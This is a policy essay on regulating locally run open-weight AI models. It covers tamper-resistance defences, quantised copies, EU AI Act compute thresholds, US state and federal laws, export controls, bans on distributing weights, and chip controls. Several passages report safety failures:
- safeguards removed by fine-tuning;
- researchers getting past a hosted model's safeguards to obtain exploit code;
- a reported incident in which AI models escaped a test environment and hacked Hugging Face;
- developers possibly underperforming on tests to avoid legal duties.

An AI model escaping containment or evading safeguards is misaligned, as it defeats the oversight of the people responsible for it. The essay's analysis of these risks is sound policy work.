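According to Casper and colleagues, most such defences fail within dozens of steps when outside researchers attack them, and the best last a few hundred. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, but this worked no better than filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

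A defence may stop the attack its inventor tried but fail against a slightly different one. *TamperBench* (2026) is designed to make testing harder to pass by accident. It tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and varies the training settings for each pairing of model and attack. A developer that wants to claim its model resists tampering should have to pass this sort of test, preferably with someone else choosing the attacks.

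*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes using stronger simulated attacks during training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences weaken when an attacker keeps training the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) warns that showing information is absent from a model doesn't prove the model will resist tampering, which also matters for filtering. For now, a developer deciding whether to release a model should assume that a skilled attacker will get past its tamper resistance, and should treat any delay it causes as an extra benefit.

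### Quantised and fine-tuned versions

Most people who run models at home don't run the exact file that the developer tested. For gpt-oss the difference is small, because OpenAI trained the models to work with 4-bit weights and released them that way. For many other models, someone other than the developer makes the 4-bit version after release.

Quantisation usually makes a model slightly less capable, so a worst-case test of the original should also cover what a quantised copy can do. But that test doesn't show how the copy will behave. Casper and colleagues list quantisation among the changes that can weaken a model's safety, along with deleting some of its weights or merging it with another model. A developer that publishes a quantised version should therefore repeat the refusal tests on that version, plus a few ability tests to catch faults. CAISI did something similar with GLM-5.2 when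 it ran an eight-bit version and checked that the scores on two benchmarks matched those Z.ai had reported.

Fine-tuned versions are harder to deal with because they can gain abilities. A model fine-tuned to write friendlier emails doesn't need a new biology test, and OpenAI's worst-case training was meant to cover far more ambitious changes. But METR points out that the tests did not cover the case of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. Such a start-up would create a new risk and should run new tests before releasing the model.

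Nobody can test every modified version of a model. Thousands of models modified to disable safeguards already exist, and platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find the ones that break their rules. It would make sense to start with versions that add skill in biology or hacking, then test widely downloaded ones.

The original models need retesting too, even though their files never change. Better search tools or agent software could let gpt-oss-20b do things in 2027 that it couldn't do in August 2025. People who have to defend against the model would learn from a new test what it can do.

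## Working out which laws apply to a locally run model

OpenAI chose to run worst-case tests on gpt-oss. Whether a law requires other developers to do the same, and what it requires of people who later download the model, depends on five questions:

1. Who made the model?
2. How much computation did they use to train it?
3. Has anyone changed it since, and by how much?
4. Who is using it?
5. What are they using it for?

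Running the model on a private machine doesn't usually change which laws apply, but it makes that harder for anyone else to determine.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's 2024 AI Act, amended in July 2026, has separate rules for models and for systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that the Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. This "legal provider" may never host the model for anyone.

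The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will enforce the AI Act's rules on models, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A developer that uploads a model to a public repository has put it on the market, and the developer, not the repository, is the legal provider. This also applies to companies outside the EU, so Alibaba is the legal provider of Qwen3.8-27B.

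Most of these rules cover "general-purpose" models. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations, meaning single calculations such as a multiplication. For a dense model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 operations. It passes the threshold, although at 4.5 bits per weight it would take up about a third of a gigabyte and could run on a phone. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, falls just short. Nearly every current language model that people run at home counts, but a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't, however much computation went into training it.

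The developer's duties then depend on the licence and on whether the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
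| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A model belongs in the open-source column only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, and its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Research-only licences don't qualify, and neither do licences like Llama 2's, which required the largest companies to get separate permission. A developer can still sell optional support and forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

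Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

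These powers work best against companies with customers or assets in Europe. Alibaba does business there, but a small foreign laboratory might have neither, and the open-source exemption means it doesn't need a representative in the EU. An order to withdraw a model could stop only official downloads and commercial hosting.

### How small models stay below the systemic-risk threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but promising good safeguards won't get the model reclassified.

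The table applies the formula to models of several sizes, assuming each was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B. For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count usually includes only the active parameters.

| Model | Parameters counted | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 35 billion in total | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 6% |
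| Dense, 27 billion | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% |
| Dense, 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 | 69% |
| Mixture of experts the size of Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.2 × 10^25 | 225% |

A dense model would need about 46 billion parameters to cross the threshold with this much data, slightly more than the 40 billion that Epoch AI took as the limit for an RTX 5090. A 27-billion-parameter model would need 62 trillion tokens to cross it. The threshold therefore leaves out most of the models that fit on a gaming card, while a model the size of Kimi K3 would cross it after 16 trillion tokens.

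Developers can also estimate computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b. At the speed and 50% utilisation in the Commission's example for the same type of chip, that comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. The Act therefore probably didn't require the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran on the model.

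Distillation helps small models stay below the threshold. Suppose a large model with 95 billion active parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 2.1 × 10^25 operations. It then generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a 27-billion-parameter model. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the trillion tokens take 1.9 × 10^23. The European Commission counts those operations towards the small model's total, but not the ones used to train the large model. The small model's total rises only from 5.8 to 6.0 × 10^24, even if it has gained much of the large model's ability.

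The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. But the Act's test is whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to keep rising. Qwen3.8-27B roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had been a leading model nine months earlier. An ability that counts as a systemic risk one year may therefore not count the next, when it reaches home computers. The Act also lets the Commission consider a model's reach, partly through its number of registered users, but a model run on a private computer has no registered users.

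### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a model above it must publish a report when releasing the model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Releasing the weights counts as deploying the model, so an open licence does not exempt the developer. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

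New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and also target large developers, which they define by computation and revenue. New York gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws hardly affect models that run at home. A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 620 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 17 times as many as Qwen3-8B was trained on. Even a model the size of Kimi K3 would need 160 trillion.

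Congress could go further, but it had not passed any of the main proposals by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that three of them would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They would affect open weights in different ways:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. For an open-weight model, that is the only point at which a refusal can fully work, so a regulator would have to be much surer of its decision than with a hosted model.
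- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The hard question for open weights is whether Alibaba should pay when a stranger has fine-tuned its model and given it access to a bank account.
- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend mostly on how the regulator used its power to block models.

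The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* argues that the act would criminalise today's AI. If the traits are defined that broadly, the ban could cover models that people already have on their computers, and enforcing it against those models would mean searching private machines.

### The case for compute thresholds and the alternatives

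Compute thresholds are useful because developers can estimate the computation before training starts, which lets a regulator learn about a model before its abilities can be tested. The estimate combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies from paperwork.

But training computation is a poor guide to a model's ability when training methods keep improving. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train if Meta used 15 trillion tokens, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which roughly matched OpenAI's o3 in 2026, took about a tenth as many if Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens. A threshold low enough to include the Qwen model would also include the much weaker Llama model and hundreds of others.

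Political pressure on the EU's threshold has mostly been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The July amendments left it at 10^25. Raising it would let the Commission's small team concentrate on the strongest models, but would leave models small enough to run at home even further below it.

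One alternative is to test what a model can do. The Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria. Testing would identify a capable model however little computation was used to train it, but a developer could deliberately make its model do badly to avoid the extra duties, and someone has to pay for the tests. Another option is to regulate developers by size, as the American state laws partly do. A rule covering every model from a company with more than $500 million in revenue would include Alibaba's small models but exempt a start-up with a very capable one.

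For models that people run at home, a combination of measures would work better than any single one. Developers could keep notifying regulators about large training runs. If a smaller model scores above a set level on general benchmarks, anyone about to publish its weights could first run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities. That level would have to stay fixed, because local models would never reach one that rose with the best models.

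### When changing a model brings new duties

The European Commission considers someone who changes a model to be its legal provider in the EU if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that a change meets this test if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Suppose a firm fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B on 50 million tokens of its own documents. This takes 6 × 27 billion × 50 million, or about 8 × 10^18 operations. If Alibaba trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, a third of the original computation is 1.9 × 10^24 operations, about 240,000 times as many as the firm used. An RTX 5090 running continuously at 200 trillion operations a second would take around 300 years to perform that many.

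If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computation Alibaba used, the limit is a third of 10^23, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The firm's computation would still be only about 1/4,000 of the lower limit. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission therefore expects modifiers to become legal providers only in exceptional cases. Their duties would then cover only the change they made, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the changed model would also count as a model with systemic risk, and they would have the full set of duties.

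The one-third rule spares thousands of people who make harmless changes, but it is badly suited to cases where someone removes a model's safeguards. Removing Llama 2's refusals, for instance, took only an hour on one graphics card. Such a change might significantly alter a model's systemic risk, and the rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the person responsible as a legal provider. It would first have to find that person, and an anonymous uploader who makes no money from the model may fall outside the Act anyway, because the Act's definition of supplying a model requires commercial activity.

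### Three users of one model

Suppose three people download Qwen3.8-27B. One is a hobbyist who writes stories with it at home. The second works for a German firm that fine-tunes it to screen job applicants. The third runs a company that installs it on office computers and sells the package as an assistant under its own brand.

| | Hobbyist | German firm | Reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provider of the model? | No | No | No |
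| Legal provider of a system? | No | Yes, high-risk | Yes, possibly high-risk |
| Who enforces the AI Act? | Nobody | National authority | National authority |
| Other laws most likely to matter | Criminal law, copyright | Data protection, discrimination law | Product liability, contract law |

The hobbyist has no obligations under the Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Removing the model's refusals doesn't change that. The exemption wouldn't cover using the same computer to write advertisements for paying clients, because it depends on the purpose of the use, not on where the machine is.

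The German firm has the most obligations, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. The Act covers systems that a firm builds for its own use, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that it can also cover models that a company never releases. As the system's legal provider, the firm must assess the system's risks, document it, build in human oversight and check that it meets the Act's requirements. As the system's user, or "deployer", the firm must also put a competent person in charge and tell workers' representatives about the system. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, even if it chose a local model so that it could delete everything after a few days.

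Whether a recruitment tool is high-risk depends on what it does. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, describes draft Commission guidance under which a tool that filters candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions. A tool that points a recruiter to the relevant data could be exempt because the task is preparatory, though the hiring firm would have to register it. A tool that checks the job advertisement for discriminatory wording isn't high-risk.

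The firm also needs a written agreement with Alibaba. The Act requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to have one with whoever supplies its components, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose models. A firm that has only downloaded the model has no such agreement, and Alibaba has little reason to negotiate one with every small firm in Europe. Many firms will probably have to rely on the published model card and their own tests.

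These high-risk duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. According to Mayer Brown, a system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that starts screening applicants in 2026 and makes only minor design changes could therefore avoid the duties for years. But data protection and discrimination law apply from the first day. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, a rejected applicant who can point to signs of discrimination can claim compensation, and the employer then has to prove that it didn't discriminate. American employers face similar rules. Illinois, for example, has banned discriminatory uses of AI in hiring since January 2026, whatever the size of the model.

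The reseller didn't train the model, but it is the legal provider of the assistant it sells. It must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and since 2 December 2026 it has also had to mark the assistant's output in a form that other software can detect. Releasing the assistant as open source would not remove these duties. Under the draft guidance, the system counts as high-risk if the reseller advertises it for any office task without ruling out uses such as recruitment. Excluding those uses in its sales brochure could save the reseller a lot of work.

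If a developer's terms clearly exclude the EU, a company that builds the model into a system and puts that system into use there becomes the legal provider of the model as well as the system. It would then have to produce a copyright policy and a summary of training data it has never seen. Both businesses should therefore read the licence before they download the weights.

National authorities would supervise both companies, while the Commission supervises Alibaba as the model's developer. If Alibaba does not meet its obligations, the reseller can complain to the Commission. SB 53 and the other state laws would impose no obligations on the three users, even if they all lived in California, because none of them trained a frontier model.

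### Liability and criminal law

The AI Act mostly aims to prevent harm, while other laws determine who is liable when it happens. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone or destroys their personal data, they can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who shares a fine-tuned model for free is probably not liable under it. A company that builds the same model into a product can be liable, and may be unable to recover the compensation from anyone else.

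Running the assistant on the customer's own machine may make such a case harder to prove, because no hosting company has logs. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses. But if the only records were on the customer's computer and the customer has deleted them, the manufacturer may have nothing to hand over.

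Criminal law applies to hobbyists the AI Act doesn't cover, whatever tool they use. In a fraud case, prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and the user's chat history, if still on the disk, can be good evidence of it.

The EU's newest AI ban shows how the two kinds of law fit together. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to developers whose systems are meant to produce such material, or can easily produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends on how the developer released the system, for example as open source. The developer of a downloadable image generator can filter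 its training data and train it to refuse, but can't cut off an abuser's access.

The ban also covers people who use a system to make such material, but the exemption for personal use seems to apply to someone who does it privately at home. That person can still go to prison under national criminal law, which the regulation leaves in place.

### Why copyright is hard to enforce against local use

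Copyright law applies to local models, but rights holders have few ways to discover a breach. If a fan fine-tunes a model on a novelist's books and asks it for a sequel, nobody else sees the request or the result. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) argues that the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive relied on a few large platforms that could police what people shared, and that local models undermine this approach. Glyn Moody, who wrote the article, is a long-standing critic of copyright law, but the practical point is sound.

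When people run models locally, rights holders lose the chance to obtain a hosting company's logs in a lawsuit, as happened when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats. The legal blog IPKat, which Moody also quotes, suggests that they lose user data they would otherwise get through the AI Act's copyright provision, but that provision doesn't give them any such data. It requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright, including the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of training.

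Before a model is released, copyright holders can still check the developer's public summary of its training content, which even open-source developers must publish. After release, they can sue people who publish or sell copied work, and ask websites to take down models fine-tuned on their work. If a fan uses a model to write a sequel to a novel and keeps it on their laptop, the novelist will almost certainly never find out, though the sequel also does the novelist much less harm than one on sale.

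## Restricting the supply of weights and hardware

Laws on how people use a model are hard to enforce on private computers, so governments have also looked at ways to keep models from reaching them. In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can get a hosted model withdrawn. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

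Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi family. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

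Anthropic settled the dispute over Fable 5 by adding a filter. If the Commerce Department had instead sent OpenAI a letter about gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, OpenAI could have removed its official download, but it couldn't have added a filter to the copies on other people's machines.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that weights probably count as "technology" under the export rules, so giving them to a foreigner can be an export. But the rules make an exception for software that is already widely available. Offering a hosted model may not be an export at all, because users receive answers and never see the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn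 the June order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The export rules therefore apply most clearly to weights that a developer has not yet released.

The shutdown also gave people a reason to prefer models that nobody can withdraw. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe GLM-5.2, released a day later, as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order could only have affected its timing and marketing. But Z.ai did advertise it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders.

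### Before the weights are public

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints, the stages that a product has to pass through and that a government can control. Candidates include training chips, the developer's decision to publish and large hosting companies, but not a laptop that already holds the file. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods, which supports Khawam's caution.

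A government could require developers to get a licence before they publish model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an earlier American rule on weights, deliberately didn't go that far. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that it controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight one, since restricting a model does little if anyone can download one that is just as capable. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

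Requiring a licence to publish weights would cover American models such as gpt-oss, but not the Qwen models that many people run at home, because the Chinese company Alibaba can publish them from China. Lawful users would lose some American models and turn to Chinese ones, which is the opposite of what the US government wants.

The Chinese government could do much more than the American one to limit what home users can download. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models, and predicted that the stream of highly capable releases would soon end. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China has not decided how to balance openness in AI with "security and controllability", both of which Xi Jinping called for that month. Alibaba was still publishing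 weights in December, when it released Qwen4-35B-A3B. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the option under discussion is to restrict only China's most advanced models. Small models might then remain available.

### Sites that distribute weights

Most people get weights from a few websites, the best known being Hugging Face. Nvidia now owns it, so American authorities could easily order it to remove a model. Removing a model from both Hugging Face and Ollama's library would probably stop many beginners from getting it.

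Restricting downloads of weights wouldn't stop anyone determined to get them. A 17 GB copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes about 23 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second and fits on a cheap USB stick. Even Kimi K3's 1,490 GB would take only 33 hours at that speed, and one person can pass a copy on to many others. Alibaba also runs its own repository, ModelScope, in China. A site can block a known file by its hash, but quantising the model again produces a file with a different hash.

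Lawful users would bear much of the burden. Someone who can no longer get a model from its developer's official page may download a copy from a stranger, who could have tampered with it. An order that excluded only foreigners would force a download site to check every visitor's nationality or stop serving everyone, the same problem Anthropic had in June. Takedowns make more sense for particular modified models, such as those built to produce abuse images, because removing these models reduces casual access and few people have a lawful use for them.

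Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, written with Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, or a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend on what the ban prohibits:

| Prohibited act | Whom the government would have to police | Existing copies at home |
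|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | A small number of developers, many of them abroad | Unaffected |
| Hosting a model for others | Cloud and hosting companies | Unaffected |
| Downloading weights | Potentially anyone with an internet connection | Unaffected |
| Possessing weights | Anyone with a computer or a disk | Illegal, but hard to find |

Enforcing a ban on possessing weights would mean searching private computers. A ban on publishing them would be the least intrusive, but it would need China's cooperation. As for sovereignty, Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model builds on Qwen. A country in that position could keep using the version it has, but might not get the next one.

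An American ban would also face challenges in court. Sharma writes that a ban on downloads might not be lawful, because the president's emergency sanctions powers don't extend to "informational materials" and weights may fall into that category. Free speech is another problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. When officials have to approve speech in advance, American courts have generally required short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A regulator bound by similar rules couldn't leave an application to publish weights undecided for a year.

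### Kimi K3 and the companies that host models

Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. Other officials disagreed. The Decoder reports that the Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models by that summer, but that advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them.

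Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026 and whose weights it published on 27 July, revived the argument. The model came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". News reports described several options, including official security warnings, supply-chain rules and two stronger measures.

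The first was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) says this would effectively cut off American access to their models. Listing a developer would make it harder for it to buy American chips and would deter business partners. But the list mainly restricts what a company can receive, so it would do little to stop Americans from using weights the company has already released. According to TechRadar, the government had earlier come close to listing DeepSeek but held back to avoid escalating tensions with China.

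The second option was an executive order aimed at hosting companies. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that American companies could have hosted Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. Few companies could honestly guarantee the security of any software, so many would probably have dropped the models. Because Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, this would have ended a lot of its American use. Moonshot's licence makes K3 even easier to control this way, since large hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

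The effect on a small model would be different, because someone who rents Qwen3.8-27B from an American host could switch to a foreign host or run the model on their own graphics card. In either case, an American company that might have noticed fraud would no longer see the requests. **A rule that drives small models off hosting services could therefore reduce oversight.** Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. That supports requiring hosts to know their customers and act on signs of crime, but not making them liable for everything a model does.

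Lawful users of hosted or self-hosted open-weight models would also lose a way to do work that closed models sometimes block. Uren describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack commands it had to submit. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

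*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no Entity List action had followed by mid-October. The voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August explicitly excludes open models once developers release them. In November the administration was considering a much milder rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). People would still be free to choose their models, but the law would change what they run at home only if it led to good small models. Beam, an American open-weight model released in October, has 501 billion parameters and would take up about 280 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter.

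### Government purchasing

The restrictions Congress has passed apply to the government's own purchases and systems. The annual defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Such rules are relatively easy to enforce because the government controls its own machines and can write conditions into contracts.

Two proposals from 2026 would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would restrict models from ten named Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. It would also restrict "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. A quantised copy of Qwen3.8-27B would therefore still be restricted if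 a company renamed it.

A company might be able to hide its model's origin, as Anysphere's customers discovered when an outsider identified the base model behind Composer 2. Distillation is even harder to judge. If a developer fine-tunes an American model on a few thousand answers from Qwen, somebody has to decide whether the result is "substantially derived" from Qwen. A strict reading would force contractors to investigate training data they have never seen, while a loose one would be easy to evade.

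The rules wouldn't apply to a contractor's employee who uses Qwen at home for personal projects, but they could affect private companies that don't sell directly to the government. A software firm with some federal customers may find it simpler to drop Chinese models from all its products than to maintain two versions, and its other customers would lose the cheaper option. Zhou also expects defence contractors and regulated businesses to become more cautious.

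### Security and dependence

Supporters of restrictions have a serious security argument. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says officials are alarmed by Chinese models that combine strong coding ability, low prices, downloadable weights and a lack of guardrails. Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models but expects that, with their safeguards removed, they will soon be capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

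Dependence on suppliers is a separate worry. Sharma compares open-weight models to the telecoms equipment that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sold around the world with cheap state credit. Buyers got modern networks but found it hard to change suppliers. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

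Sharma accepts that weights differ from a telephone mast, because nobody can take back a downloaded file. Users still depend on the next release and on the chips, cloud services and training courses that come with the model. This dependence matters less to a hobbyist than to a ministry. If Alibaba stopped publishing small models, a home user would keep Qwen4 but fall further behind the best models each month. A ministry might have to retrain its staff and rebuild its software. Sharma proposes that the United States offer better open models, with affordable computing power to run them. The dependence argument therefore supports competing with Chinese models, but not necessarily banning them.

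### Competition and political freedom

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that more than 150 companies signed, concedes that open weights carry risks but opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need capable models too and that businesses shouldn't have to depend on a single provider. A Brookings analysis compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices, and warns that other countries could retaliate.

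Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while cheap open models take customers from closed developers. Uren cites a source close to the administration who says that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, makes a political case for open-weight models that doesn't depend on price. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, he imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her requests could reach the authorities, and she may not have a credit card that the company accepts. A local model solves both problems. Gladstein says activists have already used AI to build tools for organising protests securely and helping the families of jailed dissidents.

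Gladstein concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone can't run the personal assistants activists need. Many dissidents won't own a computer with a good graphics card, and police who seize the machine may find the chat history on it. Running a model locally also doesn't hide the emails and messages the dissident sends afterwards. But for someone who has a suitable computer, no hosted service offers quite the same protection. An American export order would affect this person first, because they are a foreign national.

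Some critics of a ban still want controls. Tech Policy Press published an argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes allowing any model, Chinese or American, onto the market only if it passes tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testing is fairer than judging a model by its country of origin. The requirement would work for Moonshot's paid service and for American hosts, but anyone could still be able to download a failed model from the internet.

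The freedom argument is strongest for small models that people run privately, which are also the hardest to restrict. Controls on hosting and purchasing mostly affect large models, and they do less damage to privacy. A government worried about the most capable open models could therefore start with these controls, without trying to police home computers.

### Chips for training

Physical goods are easier to stop at a border than files, so the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. This could delay future open-weight models by making them harder to train, but it does nothing about models that already exist.

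Small models are harder to delay than large ones because training them takes fewer chips. At the speed implied by OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-120b, training a 27-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 1,500 data-centre chips three months. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need nearly 6,000 chips over the same period. These figures leave out failed experiments and the training of any larger model used for distillation. Even so, a limit on chips that seriously slowed a frontier developer could still leave enough to train a model that runs at home.

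Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that chip controls have failed, since Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of tightening restrictions. This evidence is inconclusive because the gap might have closed even faster without the controls. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that in July 2026 the Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had access to advanced American chips. If they did, some of the Chinese models' progress would be due to weak enforcement.

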